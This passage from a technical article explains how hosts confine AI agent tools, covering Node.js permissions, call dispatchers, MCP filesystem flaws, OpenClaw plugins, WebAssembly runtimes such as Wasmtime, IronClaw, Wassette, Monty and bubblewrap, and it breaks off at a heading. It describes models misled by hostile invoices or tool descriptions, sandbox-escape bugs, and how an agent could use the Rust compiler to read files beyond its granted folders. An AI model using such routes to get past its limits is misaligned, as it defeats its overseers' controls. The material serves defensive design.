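Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, has a more recent permission system. When a user starts a program with the `--permission` option, Node.js blocks access to files, the network, other programs and native code unless the user has allowed it. The Node.js 26.14 documentation, *Permissions*, compares this system to a "seat belt". The system keeps trusted code from using a resource by mistake, but malicious code can bypass it. Node.js trusts any code a user tells it to run.

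Some of the documented gaps also affect programs that aren't malicious. Node.js follows symbolic links out of a permitted folder, so the user must make sure the folder contains no relative links. For the bookkeeper, this would mean checking every set of files that a client sends. The file permissions apply to the main file module, but a program may still reach files through the built-in database module. A file that is already open stays usable regardless of the permissions. A program can permanently give up a permission while it runs, but it has to close any files and connections it opened earlier.

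A restricted Node.js program can also signal another Node.js program belonging to the same user, even an unrestricted one, and make it open its debugging interface. The Node.js project does not treat this as a bug, because the operating system controls which programs may signal each other. The Node.js documentation recommends separate user accounts or operating-system isolation.

The permissions apply to the whole process, which is the main limitation for an agent host. If the host loads the summariser as a plugin, it cannot give the plugin less access than it has itself. A developer who wants narrower permissions has to start the summariser as a separate Node.js process, with access to client A's folder and the report. Those narrower permissions would catch many bugs in an honest summariser. Node.js also has an audit mode, which records each operation that the permissions would have blocked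 but lets it proceed. A developer can run a trusted tool in this mode to find out what its manifest should contain.

### What a dispatcher knows about a call

The argument about code in the same process applies to tools but not to the model. The model can act only by proposing a call, which the dispatcher checks. It has no access to the host's memory, so it cannot overwrite the grant or replace `is_inside`. If the model has only sound, reviewed tools, the dispatcher therefore meets Anderson's requirements that a check be tamperproof and always invoked. The dispatcher can then stop a misdirected call even if an attacker has thoroughly misled the model.

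This depends on which tools the model has. If a tool can run arbitrary shell commands, edit the host's configuration or write code that the host later loads, the model can use it to do things the dispatcher would otherwise refuse.

The dispatcher can also apply rules that the kernel cannot, because it can interpret a call's arguments. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes one such rule for messages. By default, an agent that can send messages may write to conversations other than its current one, including those on a different chat service. Two settings confine it to the current conversation. The kernel could not enforce this rule, because it handles only encrypted data going to the chat service, whoever the recipient is. The settings cover sending, editing and deleting messages, but leave reading and shell commands to other controls.

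For the bookkeeper, a dispatcher could require that the report's file name match the client whose invoices the summariser reads. It could also refuse a second report for the same month, or ask for confirmation when the total is ten times the previous one. A host that checks calls like this can refuse them before they run and tell the model why, which helps it correct a genuine mistake.

A dispatcher's checks are least reliable when an argument is itself a program. A shell command can start a program that starts another, and a rule that checks only the outermost command misses the rest. OpenClaw now examines the commands inside common shell wrappers and refuses forms of PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, that it does not recognize. When a person has to approve a command that runs a script, OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to one specific file, and refuses to run the command if it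 cannot identify that file. Refusing is safer, though it blocks some harmless commands.

Checking web addresses leaves the same race between check and use as checking file paths. Before a tool fetches a page, the host can look up the address and confirm that it does not lead to a machine on the private network, but the tool then looks up the name again and may get a different result. OpenClaw began with such a check, found that it was not enough, and now recommends blocking private addresses in the proxy that makes the connection.

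The Go package on pkg.go.dev checks action names and also has a separate gate that compares an action's level of trust with the isolation the host can provide. The agent's own tools may run anywhere, a command the model wrote needs confinement by the kernel, and untrusted code needs a hardware boundary. The gate blocks the action if the host cannot provide the required isolation, but it allows every action if the developer has not configured a sandbox.

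### Two faults in a directory check

Even with code that isn't malicious, a dispatcher protects only as well as its checks work. In July 2025, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol's reference servers published advisories for two faults in the filesystem server, which gives a model access to files in permitted directories. Developers use the reference servers as examples, and nobody has suggested that this one was malicious.

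One fault was in how the server compared paths. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes access to unintended files when the beginning of a path matched a permitted directory. To avoid this kind of mistake, the check has to compare whole folder names. If the bookkeeper permits the folder `client-a`, a careless version of `is_inside` also accepts the neighbouring folder `client-a-disputes`, because its name starts with the same characters.

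The other fault was that symbolic links inside a permitted directory could give access to files outside it, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws. The entry lists the fault's severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10. Version 2025.7.1 of the server fixed both faults.

A misled model can trigger either fault by proposing the wrong path, even if the tool isn't hostile, and an in-process check is supposed to handle this case. The server ran as its own process, but that process did both the check and the file access, and it had all the user's permissions. When the check wrongly accepted a path, the kernel still allowed access to any file the user could access. If the operating system had limited the server to the permitted directories, the same mistakes would have exposed much less. A folder handle with a strict lookup rule would have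 avoided both faults.

Directory checks are among the simplest a host performs, so the faults in them suggest that more complicated checks are also at risk. One response is to write each check once. OpenClaw created fs-safe partly so that plugin authors would not have to write their own path checks. OpenClaw also scans proposed changes to its code for patterns from earlier flaws, using 148 rules, each drawn from an advisory, a report or a review. Scanning makes known mistakes less likely to return, but it offers less protection against new kinds.

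### OpenClaw's plugins as trusted code

OpenClaw's current documentation is consistent with the conclusion about hostile tools. Plugins run in the same process as the Gateway, the host program that holds the user's connections and credentials, and the documentation tells users to "treat them as trusted code".

OSV's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (March 2026), for example, covers a report that OpenClaw gave plugins a helper function for running system commands. The project answered that plugins already have the same operating-system privileges as OpenClaw, so the helper crosses no additional boundary. The advisory recommends that users install only trusted plugins and list them explicitly in the configuration. OpenClaw also changed its security policy to state that such helpers are a convenience and not a sandbox.

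This position is consistent, since a hostile plugin could have started a command even without the helper. But it makes a user's protection depend almost entirely on the decision to load a plugin. OpenClaw warns before installing from an unfamiliar source and recommends pinning an exact version. Administrators can supply a program that approves or blocks each installation. OpenClaw itself does not block dangerous code found in a plugin during installation, so only the administrator's program can do so.

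When that decision fails, nothing later in the process makes up for it. GitLab's *GHSA-99qw-6mr3-36qr* (2026) describes earlier versions of OpenClaw that automatically loaded plugins from the user's working folder. If the user downloaded someone else's project and started OpenClaw there, a plugin in the project could run without the user choosing to trust it. A perfect dispatcher would not have helped, because the plugin's code ran as soon as the host loaded it.

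The host's own code can also misuse its authority on a plugin's behalf. OpenClaw lets a plugin receive web requests and decide who may send them. Averlon's *GHSA-xw77-45gv-p728* reproduces an advisory about requests that led such a plugin to start another agent. The host passed these requests on with broad administrative rights regardless of who had sent them, so an outsider could delete sessions or read their contents. The advisory rates the flaw as critical. The host was a confused deputy because it used its own rights instead of the sender's, and the plugin did not have to be malicious for this to happen.

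OpenClaw can also run an agent's coding work on a temporary cloud machine. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that this machine may call only a fixed list of the Gateway's functions, and that a dispatcher checks each call against the list. The machine's credentials expire after ten minutes, and it holds no lasting ones for the model, the code repository or the cloud service. The check resembles the one in the invoice example, but here the untrusted code does not share the Gateway's memory or run with its permissions. To use anything the Gateway holds, the code must send a request, which the dispatcher can refuse.

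## WebAssembly and restricted interpreters

A plugin can bypass the host's dispatcher because the processor runs whatever instructions the plugin contains, including the one that makes a system call. WebAssembly has no such instruction. A developer writes a tool in a language such as Rust or C and compiles it to a WebAssembly module. On the user's machine, a program called a runtime translates the module into machine code and runs it, often inside the host's process. Because the runtime generates all of the tool's machine code, it can make sure that the code stays within the module's limits.

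### Isolation inside a shared process

IronClaw runs tools in Wasmtime, an open-source runtime written in Rust. Wasmtime's *Security* attributes the isolation to several features of the WebAssembly format. These features depend on validation, in which the runtime checks every function before a module starts. It confirms that each instruction receives values of the right types and that every function, variable and memory the instruction refers to exists. If any check fails, the runtime rejects the whole module. Validation is necessary because a module may not come from a trustworthy compiler, and an attacker can write one by hand.

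A running module keeps its data in linear memory, a single array of bytes whose addresses start at zero. A pointer in the original program becomes a position in this array. The invoice summariser can use any number as an address, but the number only selects a byte in the summariser's own array. The host's grants and the exchange-rate token are elsewhere in the process, and no address in the module refers to them.

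The module's code and its call stack, which records where each function should return, are also outside the array. A bug in the module therefore cannot overwrite a return address and send the processor into the middle of a function, past a check, as a bug in an ordinary C program can. The module can jump only to points that passed validation. When it calls a function through a pointer, the runtime first checks that the function exists and has the expected type.

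A module can affect things outside its memory only by calling imports, which are functions that the module declares by name and type and the host supplies. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the summariser cannot open any, even if its code is hostile.

If the runtime is correct, this arrangement meets two of Anderson's requirements, because a module cannot alter or bypass the checks. His third requirement, a mechanism small enough to analyse completely, is harder to meet because a fast runtime contains an optimising compiler.

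### Address arithmetic in a 32-bit memory

The runtime has to keep every memory access inside the array. It could compare each address with the array's length, but these explicit checks slow programs down by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, according to Wasmtime's tuning guide. On a 64-bit machine, the runtime can usually leave them out.

Each load or store uses an address *i* that the program calculates, a fixed offset *o* in the instruction (the position of a field in a record, for example), and a size of *n* bytes. If the array starts at position *B* in the process's memory and is *L* bytes long, the access covers the bytes from *B* + *i* + *o* to *B* + *i* + *o* + *n* − 1. It is legal only if *i* + *o* + *n* ≤ *L*.

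In a 32-bit memory, *i* and *o* are each at most 2³² − 1, so their sum is at most 2³³ − 2. The machine adds them with 64-bit arithmetic, so the sum cannot wrap around. Since 2³³ bytes is 8 GiB, every access starts less than 8 GiB after *B*, whatever values the module uses.

The runtime therefore reserves 8 GiB of addresses for the module. The first 4 GiB is for the array, and the next 4 GiB is a guard region that nothing may use. Only the first *L* bytes are accessible. If the module tries to access any other part, the processor interrupts it, and the runtime turns the interruption into a trap, an error that stops the module. The processor already checks every access against its page tables, so the protection needs no extra instructions. Reserved addresses also take up almost no physical memory. A process on 64-bit Linux typically has 2⁴⁷ bytes of addresses, enough for 16,384 such reservations.

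Suppose the summariser has 16 MiB of memory, so *L* is 16,777,216, and a bug makes it read four bytes with *i* = 20,000,000 and *o* = 8. The read would start 3,222,792 bytes past the end of its memory, at an address that is reserved but inaccessible, so the summariser traps. At the extreme, *i* and *o* both have their largest value, and the access starts two bytes before the end of the guard region. An eight-byte read from there would extend past the region, but the processor stops the whole read because its first two bytes are inaccessible.

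Large offsets are rare, so a host can save address space by using a smaller guard region, such as 32 MiB. Wasmtime then adds explicit bounds checks only to instructions whose offset is larger than the guard. According to a source code comment on Searchfox, Firefox reserves memory in much the same way, but its rule also accounts for the size of the access.

Wasmtime places another 2 GiB guard region in front of the array. Correct code never touches it, but if a compiler bug made the machine treat a 32-bit address as a signed number, addresses from 2³¹ upwards would become negative and land in this region, at most 2 GiB before *B*.

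Programs that need more than 4 GiB of memory must use 64-bit addresses, and the runtime cannot reserve every address that a 64-bit module might access. Döllerer and Engelke (2024) report that runtimes go back to checking each access in software for these modules.

### Files and network access through WASI

A WebAssembly module with no imports can only compute. WASI is a standard set of imports for files, network connections, clocks and similar resources. WASI's *Security* explains how the host grants each one.

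In the first version, the host opens directories before the module starts and passes their descriptors to the module. Developers call these preopened directories. For the summariser, the host could preopen client A's invoice folder for reading and a folder for the report. The summariser opens `march/0412.pdf` relative to the first descriptor. Like a Unix process, the module cannot forge a file descriptor. A module without preopened directories cannot reach the file system.

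Version 0.2 introduced components, which are WebAssembly code packaged with a typed description of everything the code imports and exports. File access, network access, environment variables, clocks and random numbers are separate imports, so a reviewer can see from the component's file which of them it could use. The import list is better evidence than an ordinary plugin's manifest, because a component that does not import the network functions cannot open a connection.

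Version 0.2 also had a handle for the network, which a program had to pass whenever it opened a connection or looked up a name. Wasmtime's *Module network* defines the handle as representing access to the network or a subset of it. In principle, a program could have held one handle for the exchange-rate service and another for a mail server, and given each of its libraries only the one it needed.

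WASI 0.3, released on 11 June 2026, now grants network access to a component's whole "world" (all its imports and exports) and has no network handle. Any code in the component may call the connection functions, and the host checks each requested address against its rules. File access still uses descriptors.

The file descriptors are capabilities in the strict sense, but the network import fits the definition less well. A component cannot forge the import, and the import carries a right, but it doesn't name a destination. The code supplies the address as plain data, and the host checks whether it is allowed. Network access is therefore ambient within the component. If the summariser contains a library for reading PDF files, that library can contact the exchange-rate service as easily as the code that fetches the rates. If the host allows two addresses, a function that takes its address from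 the model cannot specify which permission it is using, which was the problem with Hardy's compiler.

The change probably reduced security very little in practice. According to a comment in Wasmtime's *network.rs*, the 0.2 handle is "just a placeholder" and Wasmtime checks all permissions in a separate record on the host. Two handles would therefore have carried the same rights. A developer who wants real separation can make the PDF library its own component, with no network import. The runtime then enforces the difference between the two components, though neither has internal boundaries.

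### IronClaw's interface, function by function

IronClaw's WebAssembly tools can reach the outside world only through six host functions, which its *WASM Tool Sandbox Interface* defines in place of the WASI file functions. One writes log messages, up to 1,000 per run and 4 KB each, and another returns the time in milliseconds. The other four give access to files, the network, other tools and information about secrets, and the host has to grant each of them separately.

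`workspace-read` takes a path and returns the file's contents as text. The path must be relative and must not contain "..". The tool gets the same empty result whether the file does not exist or the host has not granted access, so it cannot use the function to find out which files exist outside its grant. The tool has only the file's name, rather than a handle to it, and the host opens the file. The rule about ".." applies only to the text of the path, so if the workspace contains symbolic links, safety depends on how the host opens the file. Because the function returns only text, the summariser could not read a PDF invoice through it unless the host converted the invoice first.

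`http-request` takes a method, a URL, headers, an optional body and an optional time limit, which is 30 seconds by default. The host refuses the request unless the URL's host name and path match a permitted pattern. It also limits the rate and size of requests and adds any credentials itself, so the tool never receives them. But the tool sets the body and much of the URL, so a hostile summariser could still leak invoice details to the exchange-rate service.

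`tool-invoke` runs another tool and returns its output. The caller can reach only tools for which the host has defined an alias. This function needs the most care of the four because the invoked tool runs with its own permissions. An alias for a currency converter grants very little, but an alias for a shell tool would let the summariser do anything the shell can. Some of IronClaw's tools run outside WebAssembly, so a call can run code outside the sandbox.

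`secret-exists` takes the name of a secret and returns true or false, so the tool can report that the bookkeeper hasn't set up the exchange-rate account yet. The tool can check only permitted names and never receives a secret's value.

No function writes a file or starts a program. The summariser returns its report as the result of the run and the host saves it, so the summariser needs no write access. A tool also returns a description of itself, which the host gives to the model as guidance on when to call the tool. WebAssembly does not restrict what that text contains, so a hostile tool with no permissions could still try to misdirect the model through its description or results.

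ironclaw's *WASM sandbox for untrusted tool execution* shows grants as Rust code that starts from no access and adds one permission at a time. In a simplified version of that form, the summariser's grant could look like this:

```
capabilities = none()
    .with_workspace_read("invoices/client-a/")
    .with_http(
        host("rates.example").with_path_prefix("/v1/latest"),
        credential: "exchange-rate-token")    # the host adds it

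# Not granted:           tool-invoke, secret-exists
# Not in the interface:  writing files, starting programs,
#                        reading environment variables

limits = { memory: 10 MB, fuel: set per run, time: 60 seconds }
```

Here the summariser can open a connection only through `http-request`, so the host can enforce every line of the grant. The in-process dispatcher had a similar grant but could not enforce its entry for the exchange-rate service. Even a hostile summariser cannot access the SSH key or client B's invoices, provided the runtime and the four host functions are correct.

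### Wassette's permission prompts

IronClaw's grants come from whoever configures the tool. Wassette, a Microsoft project also built on Wasmtime, offers WebAssembly components to agents as Model Context Protocol tools. It lets the agent fetch tools and prompts the user for permission while the agent works.

Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* demonstrates this with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The user asks Copilot to load a component that fetches web pages. Copilot shows the component's address in an online registry and waits for confirmation. At first the component cannot contact any site. When the user asks for a summary of a post on opensource.microsoft.com, Copilot prompts the user to let the component access that domain, and fetches the page once the user agrees.

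The runtime enforces the user's answer, so a hostile component cannot ignore it as a hostile OpenClaw plugin could. The component's access then depends on the user's judgment. The first prompt shows where the component comes from but not what it does. The demonstration loads the version tagged "latest", and a publisher can later move that tag to different code. Wassette's components can be cryptographically signed, which confirms who published the code but not that it is harmless. The second prompt covers a whole domain, including any page there that accepts data from strangers.

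The model also takes part in requesting access. Microsoft notes that agents sometimes need prompting to deal with refused requests, and suggests telling them "please fix the permission errors". A user who types this is asking the agent to widen a tool's access. If an invoice had misled the agent into trying to contact `rates-example.net`, the bookkeeper would see a reasonable-looking request during a routine job and would have to notice the wrong address.

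### Monty: Python without host operations

Models often write short Python programs to process tool results. Monty, made by the software company Pydantic, is a Python interpreter for code that a model wrote and nobody reviewed.

Monty, a Python interpreter, is difficult to reconcile with the rule that code in the host's process can avoid the host's checks. Pydantic's *Security Model* describes it as a language-level sandbox, with no container, virtual machine or kernel filter on system calls. A Rust program can run the interpreter in its own process, but the Python code still cannot bypass the checks, because the interpreter carries out each instruction and has none that accesses the host. When a program calls `open()`, the interpreter stops and produces a description of the request, and separate host code determines how to handle it. The exceptions are the clock and the operating system's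 source of random numbers, which programs can use by default and the host can disable.

Monty's interpreter starts with no access to files, so a file operation that a developer forgets to connect doesn't work. With Java's Security Manager, by contrast, a forgotten check left a resource exposed.

The host gives a program access to files by mounting a directory at a virtual path, such as client A's folder at `/invoices`. Monty opens the directory once, as a `Dir` from the cap-std library, so a folder handle protects every operation. Monty also refuses symbolic links with absolute targets, even when the target is inside the mount. Programs see only virtual paths, so the bookkeeper's real folder names don't leak into the conversation.

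For anything else, the host can supply its own functions. These run in the host's process with all its permissions, and Monty cannot make them safe. A function `get_rates()` that takes no arguments and contacts one fixed service gives the program very little access, while one that fetches any address the program supplies gives it access to the whole network. Pydantic advises checking the arguments as carefully as any other untrusted input. Host functions in WebAssembly need the same care, because in either system a carelessly written one can undo the isolation even if the sandbox has no bugs.

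A bug in the interpreter could also let a program escape. To reduce the damage, Pydantic's native Python and JavaScript packages run each session in a separate worker process with an empty environment, so the bookkeeper's token isn't in the worker's memory unless the host passes it in. The host survives if the worker crashes, and it treats every message from the worker as untrusted. But the worker still runs under the bookkeeper's user account, so an attacker who took control of it could make system calls and read the SSH key.

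Monty also reuses workers across sessions and by default replaces each one after 1,000 uses, so a compromised worker could read later jobs. Pydantic recommends a limit of one use per worker where users do not trust each other, and a bookkeeper with two clients has a similar reason to choose that limit.

### Compiler and runtime bugs

According to WASI's documentation, its guarantees hold whatever the host process is permitted to do, which makes it stronger than typical process isolation. This is correct if the runtime has no bugs, and the host can then have all of the bookkeeper's permissions while the module has none. But a module that escapes through a runtime bug gains all the host's permissions. If the module ran in a separately confined process, it would gain only the permissions of that process.

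In April 2026 the Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime, announced twelve flaws in the runtime at once, three times as many as in all of 2025 (*Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories*, 2026). Wasmtime's developers had found eleven of them in a three-week search with language models. Two of the twelve were critical compiler errors that could let a module reach memory outside its own array. Neither affected the default compiler, Cranelift, on the x86-64 processors in most laptops and servers.

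One of the two bugs was in a part of Cranelift that researchers had formally verified, proving mathematically that it translates instructions correctly. The developers had since changed the compiler without updating the mathematical model. When they updated the model, the verification found the same bug. The team now plans to run the verification on every change to these translation rules.

The search did not find every flaw. In October the project fixed two more critical flaws in Cranelift, according to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026). One affected only ARM processors, and the other affected all types. vuln.today's *Wasmtime* lists both at 9.9 out of 10 for severity, with no public exploit known at the time. On 4 December, OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) listed another critical error in Cranelift, at 9.8.

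Other flaws were in the file-access code. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) announced a fix for a high-severity flaw. The versions in the announcement match those in Vulners' *CVE-2026-47261 Wasmtime* (2026), which describes a way around the write restriction on files the host had opened for reading only. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) rates a path-handling flaw at 8.8, also high severity.

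Such errors are possible because WASI's file rules are ordinary code in the runtime. The kernel checks only whether the host's process has permission, which it usually does. Abbadini, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *POSTER*, proposed moving the check into the kernel with eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small programs into the kernel. This also allows rules for single files instead of whole directories. In tests with ten command-line utilities, running times rose by 0.1% to 6.3% in one runtime and by 0.3% to 14.3% in Wasmtime, where the largest increase was from 14 to 16 milliseconds. The kernel check would catch a mistake in the runtime's path handling, but it is not meant to stop a module that has corrupted the runtime's memory.

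A flaw in a widely used sandbox also affects every product built on it. Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. At DEF CON 34, Underhill (2026) describes flaws in Pyodide sandboxes that affected seven products and could expose sensitive resources on the host.

WebAssembly is still useful despite these flaws. An ordinary plugin can read the SSH key without exploiting any bug, while a hostile module needs an unpatched bug that is fairly hard to exploit. But several such bugs appeared in 2026, and AI tools have made them easier to find. A host that runs third-party modules has to install updates quickly, and it is safer if it also runs the runtime in a separate process with few permissions.

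### Speculative leaks and errors inside the module

A WebAssembly module may be able to extract information about the host's memory without breaking any of the format's rules, through a Spectre attack. Processors predict which way a program will branch and start executing instructions ahead of time. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but traces remain in the caches. An attacker can measure these traces by timing later operations and deduce data that the program was never allowed to read.

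Wasmtime protects some of the checks that an attacker might get the processor to bypass during speculative execution, including those for calls through function pointers. The project considers these mitigations unfinished. The attacks require a clock, but the Bytecode Alliance warned in 2022 that removing clock functions is not enough, because attackers can build timers out of other features. Running modules in separate operating-system processes is a common defence, but it gives up some of WebAssembly's speed advantage. For the bookkeeper, the practical defence is to keep the exchange-rate token out of any process that runs an untrusted module.

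WebAssembly also does little to protect a module from its own bugs. If the summariser uses a PDF library written in C, a crafted invoice may overflow a buffer. The overflow cannot reach the host or change a return address, but it can overwrite the summariser's other data, such as the totals or the address of its next web request. An attacker who controls that data can misuse every import the summariser has. Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* does not count errors that stay inside the sandbox as vulnerabilities. It tells host developers to validate every value that comes from a module, even if they wrote the module themselves.

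Starting a fresh copy of the module for each job limits how long such corruption lasts. IronClaw does this for every run, so an invoice that corrupts the summariser on Monday does not affect Tuesday's report.

Even plain text output can have side effects, because terminals respond to special character sequences, some of which can write files or insert text as if the user had typed it. Wasmtime replaces these sequences with harmless ones when a module prints to a terminal. A host that displays a tool's output another way has to filter it itself.

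### Fuel and other limits

A module with no permissions can still loop forever or use up the machine's memory. Wasmtime lets the host prevent infinite loops by setting a fuel budget. The runtime subtracts roughly one unit for each instruction the module executes and stops the module with a trap when the fuel runs out.

Fuel measures computation rather than elapsed time, so a program uses the same amount for the same input whether the laptop is idle or busy. A program with a timeout may finish in time on an idle laptop but not on a busy one. With fuel, a developer can therefore reproduce a failure exactly. Running out of fuel does not undo what the program has already done. If the summariser is allowed to write files and stops between two writes, the first write stays on disk.

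Fuel counts only the module's own instructions. If the summariser calls a host function that takes a minute to return, that minute uses no fuel. Hosts therefore combine fuel with other limits, and IronClaw adds a timeout, a default memory limit of 10 MB and a limit on how often a tool can make requests. Compiling the module to machine code also uses no fuel, because it happens before the module runs. The Wasmtime project does not consider it a security flaw if a module makes the compiler run forever, so the host needs a separate limit on compilation.

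Monty has similar gaps. Its main time limit stops counting while a host function runs, so a program could get around it by calling quick host functions in a loop. Monty therefore has a separate limit on the number of such calls. After a program exceeds its memory or time limit, Pydantic doesn't guarantee the state of the interpreter's memory. The interpreter may still accept code and appear to work, so the host itself has to discard the session.

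### A coding agent without a shell

A host could use directory lists and fuel limits to restrict a coding agent strictly. It would provide no shell. The agent could read and write files through simple tools, search for and download Rust libraries, compile Rust code to WebAssembly, and run the result. For each run, the agent would have to list the directories that the module may use, and the host would record the list.

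The agent's possible effects therefore seem to be finite and readable. A reviewer could use the log to list every file the agent wrote directly and every directory its programs could have changed. Nobody can make such a list from a log of shell commands.

The claim is nearly right for changes to files. If the runtime has no exploitable bug, a module cannot change anything outside its listed directories. The log shows where changes were possible, but not which ones happened. The tools themselves also save the compiled module and downloaded libraries to disk, so the list needs entries for those locations, which can appear in the log too.

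The claim is false for reading, because the compiler runs outside the sandbox. Rust's *Macro include_str* documents a standard macro that inserts the contents of a text file into a program. The source code names the file, and the compiler reads it during the build. A module can therefore contain text from a directory that the host never granted, and print it when it runs. The log would show a program with no access to any directory. The compiler has the bookkeeper's permissions, so it can read the SSH key, which is normally a text file.

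This makes no difference if the agent's file reader can already open any file. But if the host has limited the reader to the project folder, the agent can use the compiler to get around the limit. Searching the source code for this one feature would not reliably prevent this, since Rust has a related feature that inserts code from another file.

The log also leaves out later effects, such as what happens when a developer runs a build script the agent wrote. When the agent searches for a library, it sends words of its own choosing to a remote server, and a list of files would not show this.

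A host can make most of the claim true again by also confining the compiler, so that it can access only the source code, the downloaded libraries and its own files. The operating system has to do the confining, because the Rust compiler is an ordinary program that opens files by path and was not built for WebAssembly's restrictions.

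## Bubblewrap: running a tool with a reduced view of the system

Bubblewrap runs an ordinary Linux program, without changing or recompiling it, in a file system that contains only the paths the caller chose. The program makes its system calls as usual and the kernel applies them to this reduced view, so a tool such as the Rust compiler cannot read a file outside it. A dispatcher checks only proposed tool calls, but these limits also cover every file the tool opens for itself and every program it starts.

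### From an empty root to a running program

The bubblewrap project's documentation and Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, a copy of the program's manual, describe how it sets up a sandbox.

Bubblewrap first creates namespaces, always including a mount namespace, which gives the new process its own table of which files and folders appear where. Changing that table normally requires administrator privileges, but on most distributions an ordinary user can create a user namespace, in which a process has those privileges over its own new namespaces and gains none outside them. The caller can also request separate namespaces for processes, the network, the host name, and shared memory.

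The new mount namespace starts with an empty root folder held in memory, with no home folder, system libraries or programs. Bubblewrap fills it with bind mounts, which make existing files or folders appear at a second path. A bind mount copies nothing, so a change made through one path shows up at the other. The caller marks each mount as read-only or writable, and the kernel refuses writes through a read-only mount even if the user owns the files.

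Bubblewrap then makes the new tree the process's root and detaches the old one. After that, no path inside the sandbox leads to the rest of the disk. If client A's folder contains a symbolic link to client B's, the link is broken because its target does not exist in this view. The directory checks described earlier had to handle such links explicitly. A hard link to one of B's files still works, as it does with a folder handle.

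Next, bubblewrap drops privileges. By default, it removes all the flags that each give the program part of an administrator's powers. It also sets a kernel option that stops setuid programs from running with their owner's rights, which are often the administrator's.

The caller can supply a seccomp filter, a small program that the Linux kernel runs before each system call to decide whether to allow it. Bubblewrap loads the filter and starts the tool. The filter can check the call's number and numeric arguments, but it cannot read memory that an argument points to. It can therefore block a whole type of socket but cannot distinguish one file name from another. Mounts control which files the tool can reach.

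The project describes bubblewrap as "not a complete, ready-made sandbox with a specific security policy". Whoever writes its arguments decides how much it protects. For example, *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, suggests testing bubblewrap with a command that binds the whole disk read-only. The command works, but the sandboxed program can still read every file the user can. The bubblewrap security policy also holds whoever writes the arguments responsible for flaws in them. When programs in Flatpak, a system for packaging Linux desktop applications, could send input to the terminal that had started them, the project counted the flaw against Flatpak.

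### A command for the invoice summariser

In this example, the summariser is in `/opt/summariser`. The host has fetched the exchange rates and saved them in a file, because the summariser will have no network access. (A broker could supply them on request instead.) The host has also created an empty output folder and compiled a system-call filter.

```
job=/home/bookkeeper/jobs/17

options=(
    # Namespaces
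    --unshare-all                   # processes, network, shared memory, ...
    --unshare-user                  # stop if this one is unavailable
    --disable-userns                # no new user namespaces inside

    # The program and what it needs to run
    --ro-bind /usr /usr
    --symlink usr/lib /lib
    --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64
    --ro-bind /opt/summariser /opt/summariser
    --proc /proc                    # information about running processes
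    --dev /dev                      # a minimal set of devices
    --size 104857600 --tmpfs /tmp   # 100 MiB of scratch space

    # The job's data
    --ro-bind /home/bookkeeper/invoices/client-a /invoices
    --ro-bind "$job/rates.json" /rates.json
    --bind "$job/out" /out
    --remount-ro /                  # make the root folder itself read-only

    # Environment, terminal and lifetime
    --clearenv
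    --setenv LANG C.UTF-8
    --chdir /out
    --new-session
    --die-with-parent
    --seccomp 10                    # read the filter from descriptor 10
)

bwrap "${options[@]}" \
    /opt/summariser/run /invoices /out/report.txt \
    10< "$job/filter.bpf"
```

The table gives the effect of each protective option. `--unshare-all` includes the network, process and shared-memory options in the first three rows.

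| Option | Effect | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| `--unshare-net` | The summariser has a private network with no outside connection | It can send invoices to any address and contact services on the laptop |
| `--unshare-pid` | It sees only processes in its own sandbox | It can list the bookkeeper's other programs with their command lines, which sometimes contain passwords, and can stop those programs |
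| `--unshare-ipc` | It has its own shared memory and semaphores | It may reach memory that other programs share |
| `--disable-userns` | It cannot create another user namespace | It can regain administrative powers over new namespaces of its own and rearrange its mounts |
| `--ro-bind` on the invoices | It can read them | With `--bind`, it can also change or delete them |
| `--tmpfs /tmp` | Its temporary files disappear when it exits | It has no `/tmp`; if the host bound the real one, it could reach other programs' files and sockets there |
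| `--clearenv` | It starts with almost no environment variables | It receives every credential in the host's environment |
| `--new-session` | It has no connection to the bookkeeper's terminal | It may be able to insert keyboard input that the shell then runs outside the sandbox |
| `--die-with-parent` | It stops if the host crashes | It can keep running with nobody supervising it |
| `--seccomp` | It can use only the kernel functions the filter allows | It can make any system call open to an unprivileged process |

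The summariser cannot read the SSH key because none of the bind mounts in these options includes it. If the host's author forgets to mount a file the summariser needs, the job may fail, but the mistake exposes nothing extra.

The host also has to detect when bubblewrap fails to start the sandbox, and must not run the summariser without it. The exit status alone is ambiguous, because `bwrap` normally returns the status of the program it ran. With the `--json-status-fd` option, bubblewrap writes a record once it has started the program, so the host can distinguish a failed set-up from a failed summariser.

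### Why a mounted folder is not a capability

The mount at `/invoices` works like a folder handle. It keeps referring to the same folder even if another program renames that folder, and the summariser cannot create a mount for client B's folder.

But the summariser asks for `/invoices/march/0412.pdf` by name, without holding or presenting the mount. The kernel then checks whether this user may read whatever has that name in this view. Every program in the sandbox therefore has the same access for the whole run, whatever the purpose of the call. If the summariser starts one helper to read PDF files and another to lay out the report, both can read all the invoices and write the report. With descriptors, the summariser could give each helper only the access that helper needs.

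This matters most for a tool server that runs all day and handles both of the bookkeeper's clients, because its view has to include both invoice folders. The host can avoid this by starting a new sandbox for each call, with only the mounts that call needs. Even then, a misled model can choose a report name that overwrites the saved exchange rates if the reports and the rates are both in writable mounts.

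Binding a user-approved path involves the same race between check and use as opening a file by name. Zed opens the path first and keeps the descriptor, so it can bind the same folder it checked. Zed does not guarantee this for files on a Windows drive that a Linux sandbox reaches through Windows' compatibility layer, because the descriptor may not stay tied to the same underlying Windows file. In tests, Zed's developers could not exploit this gap.

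### File rules in sandbox-runtime and Zed

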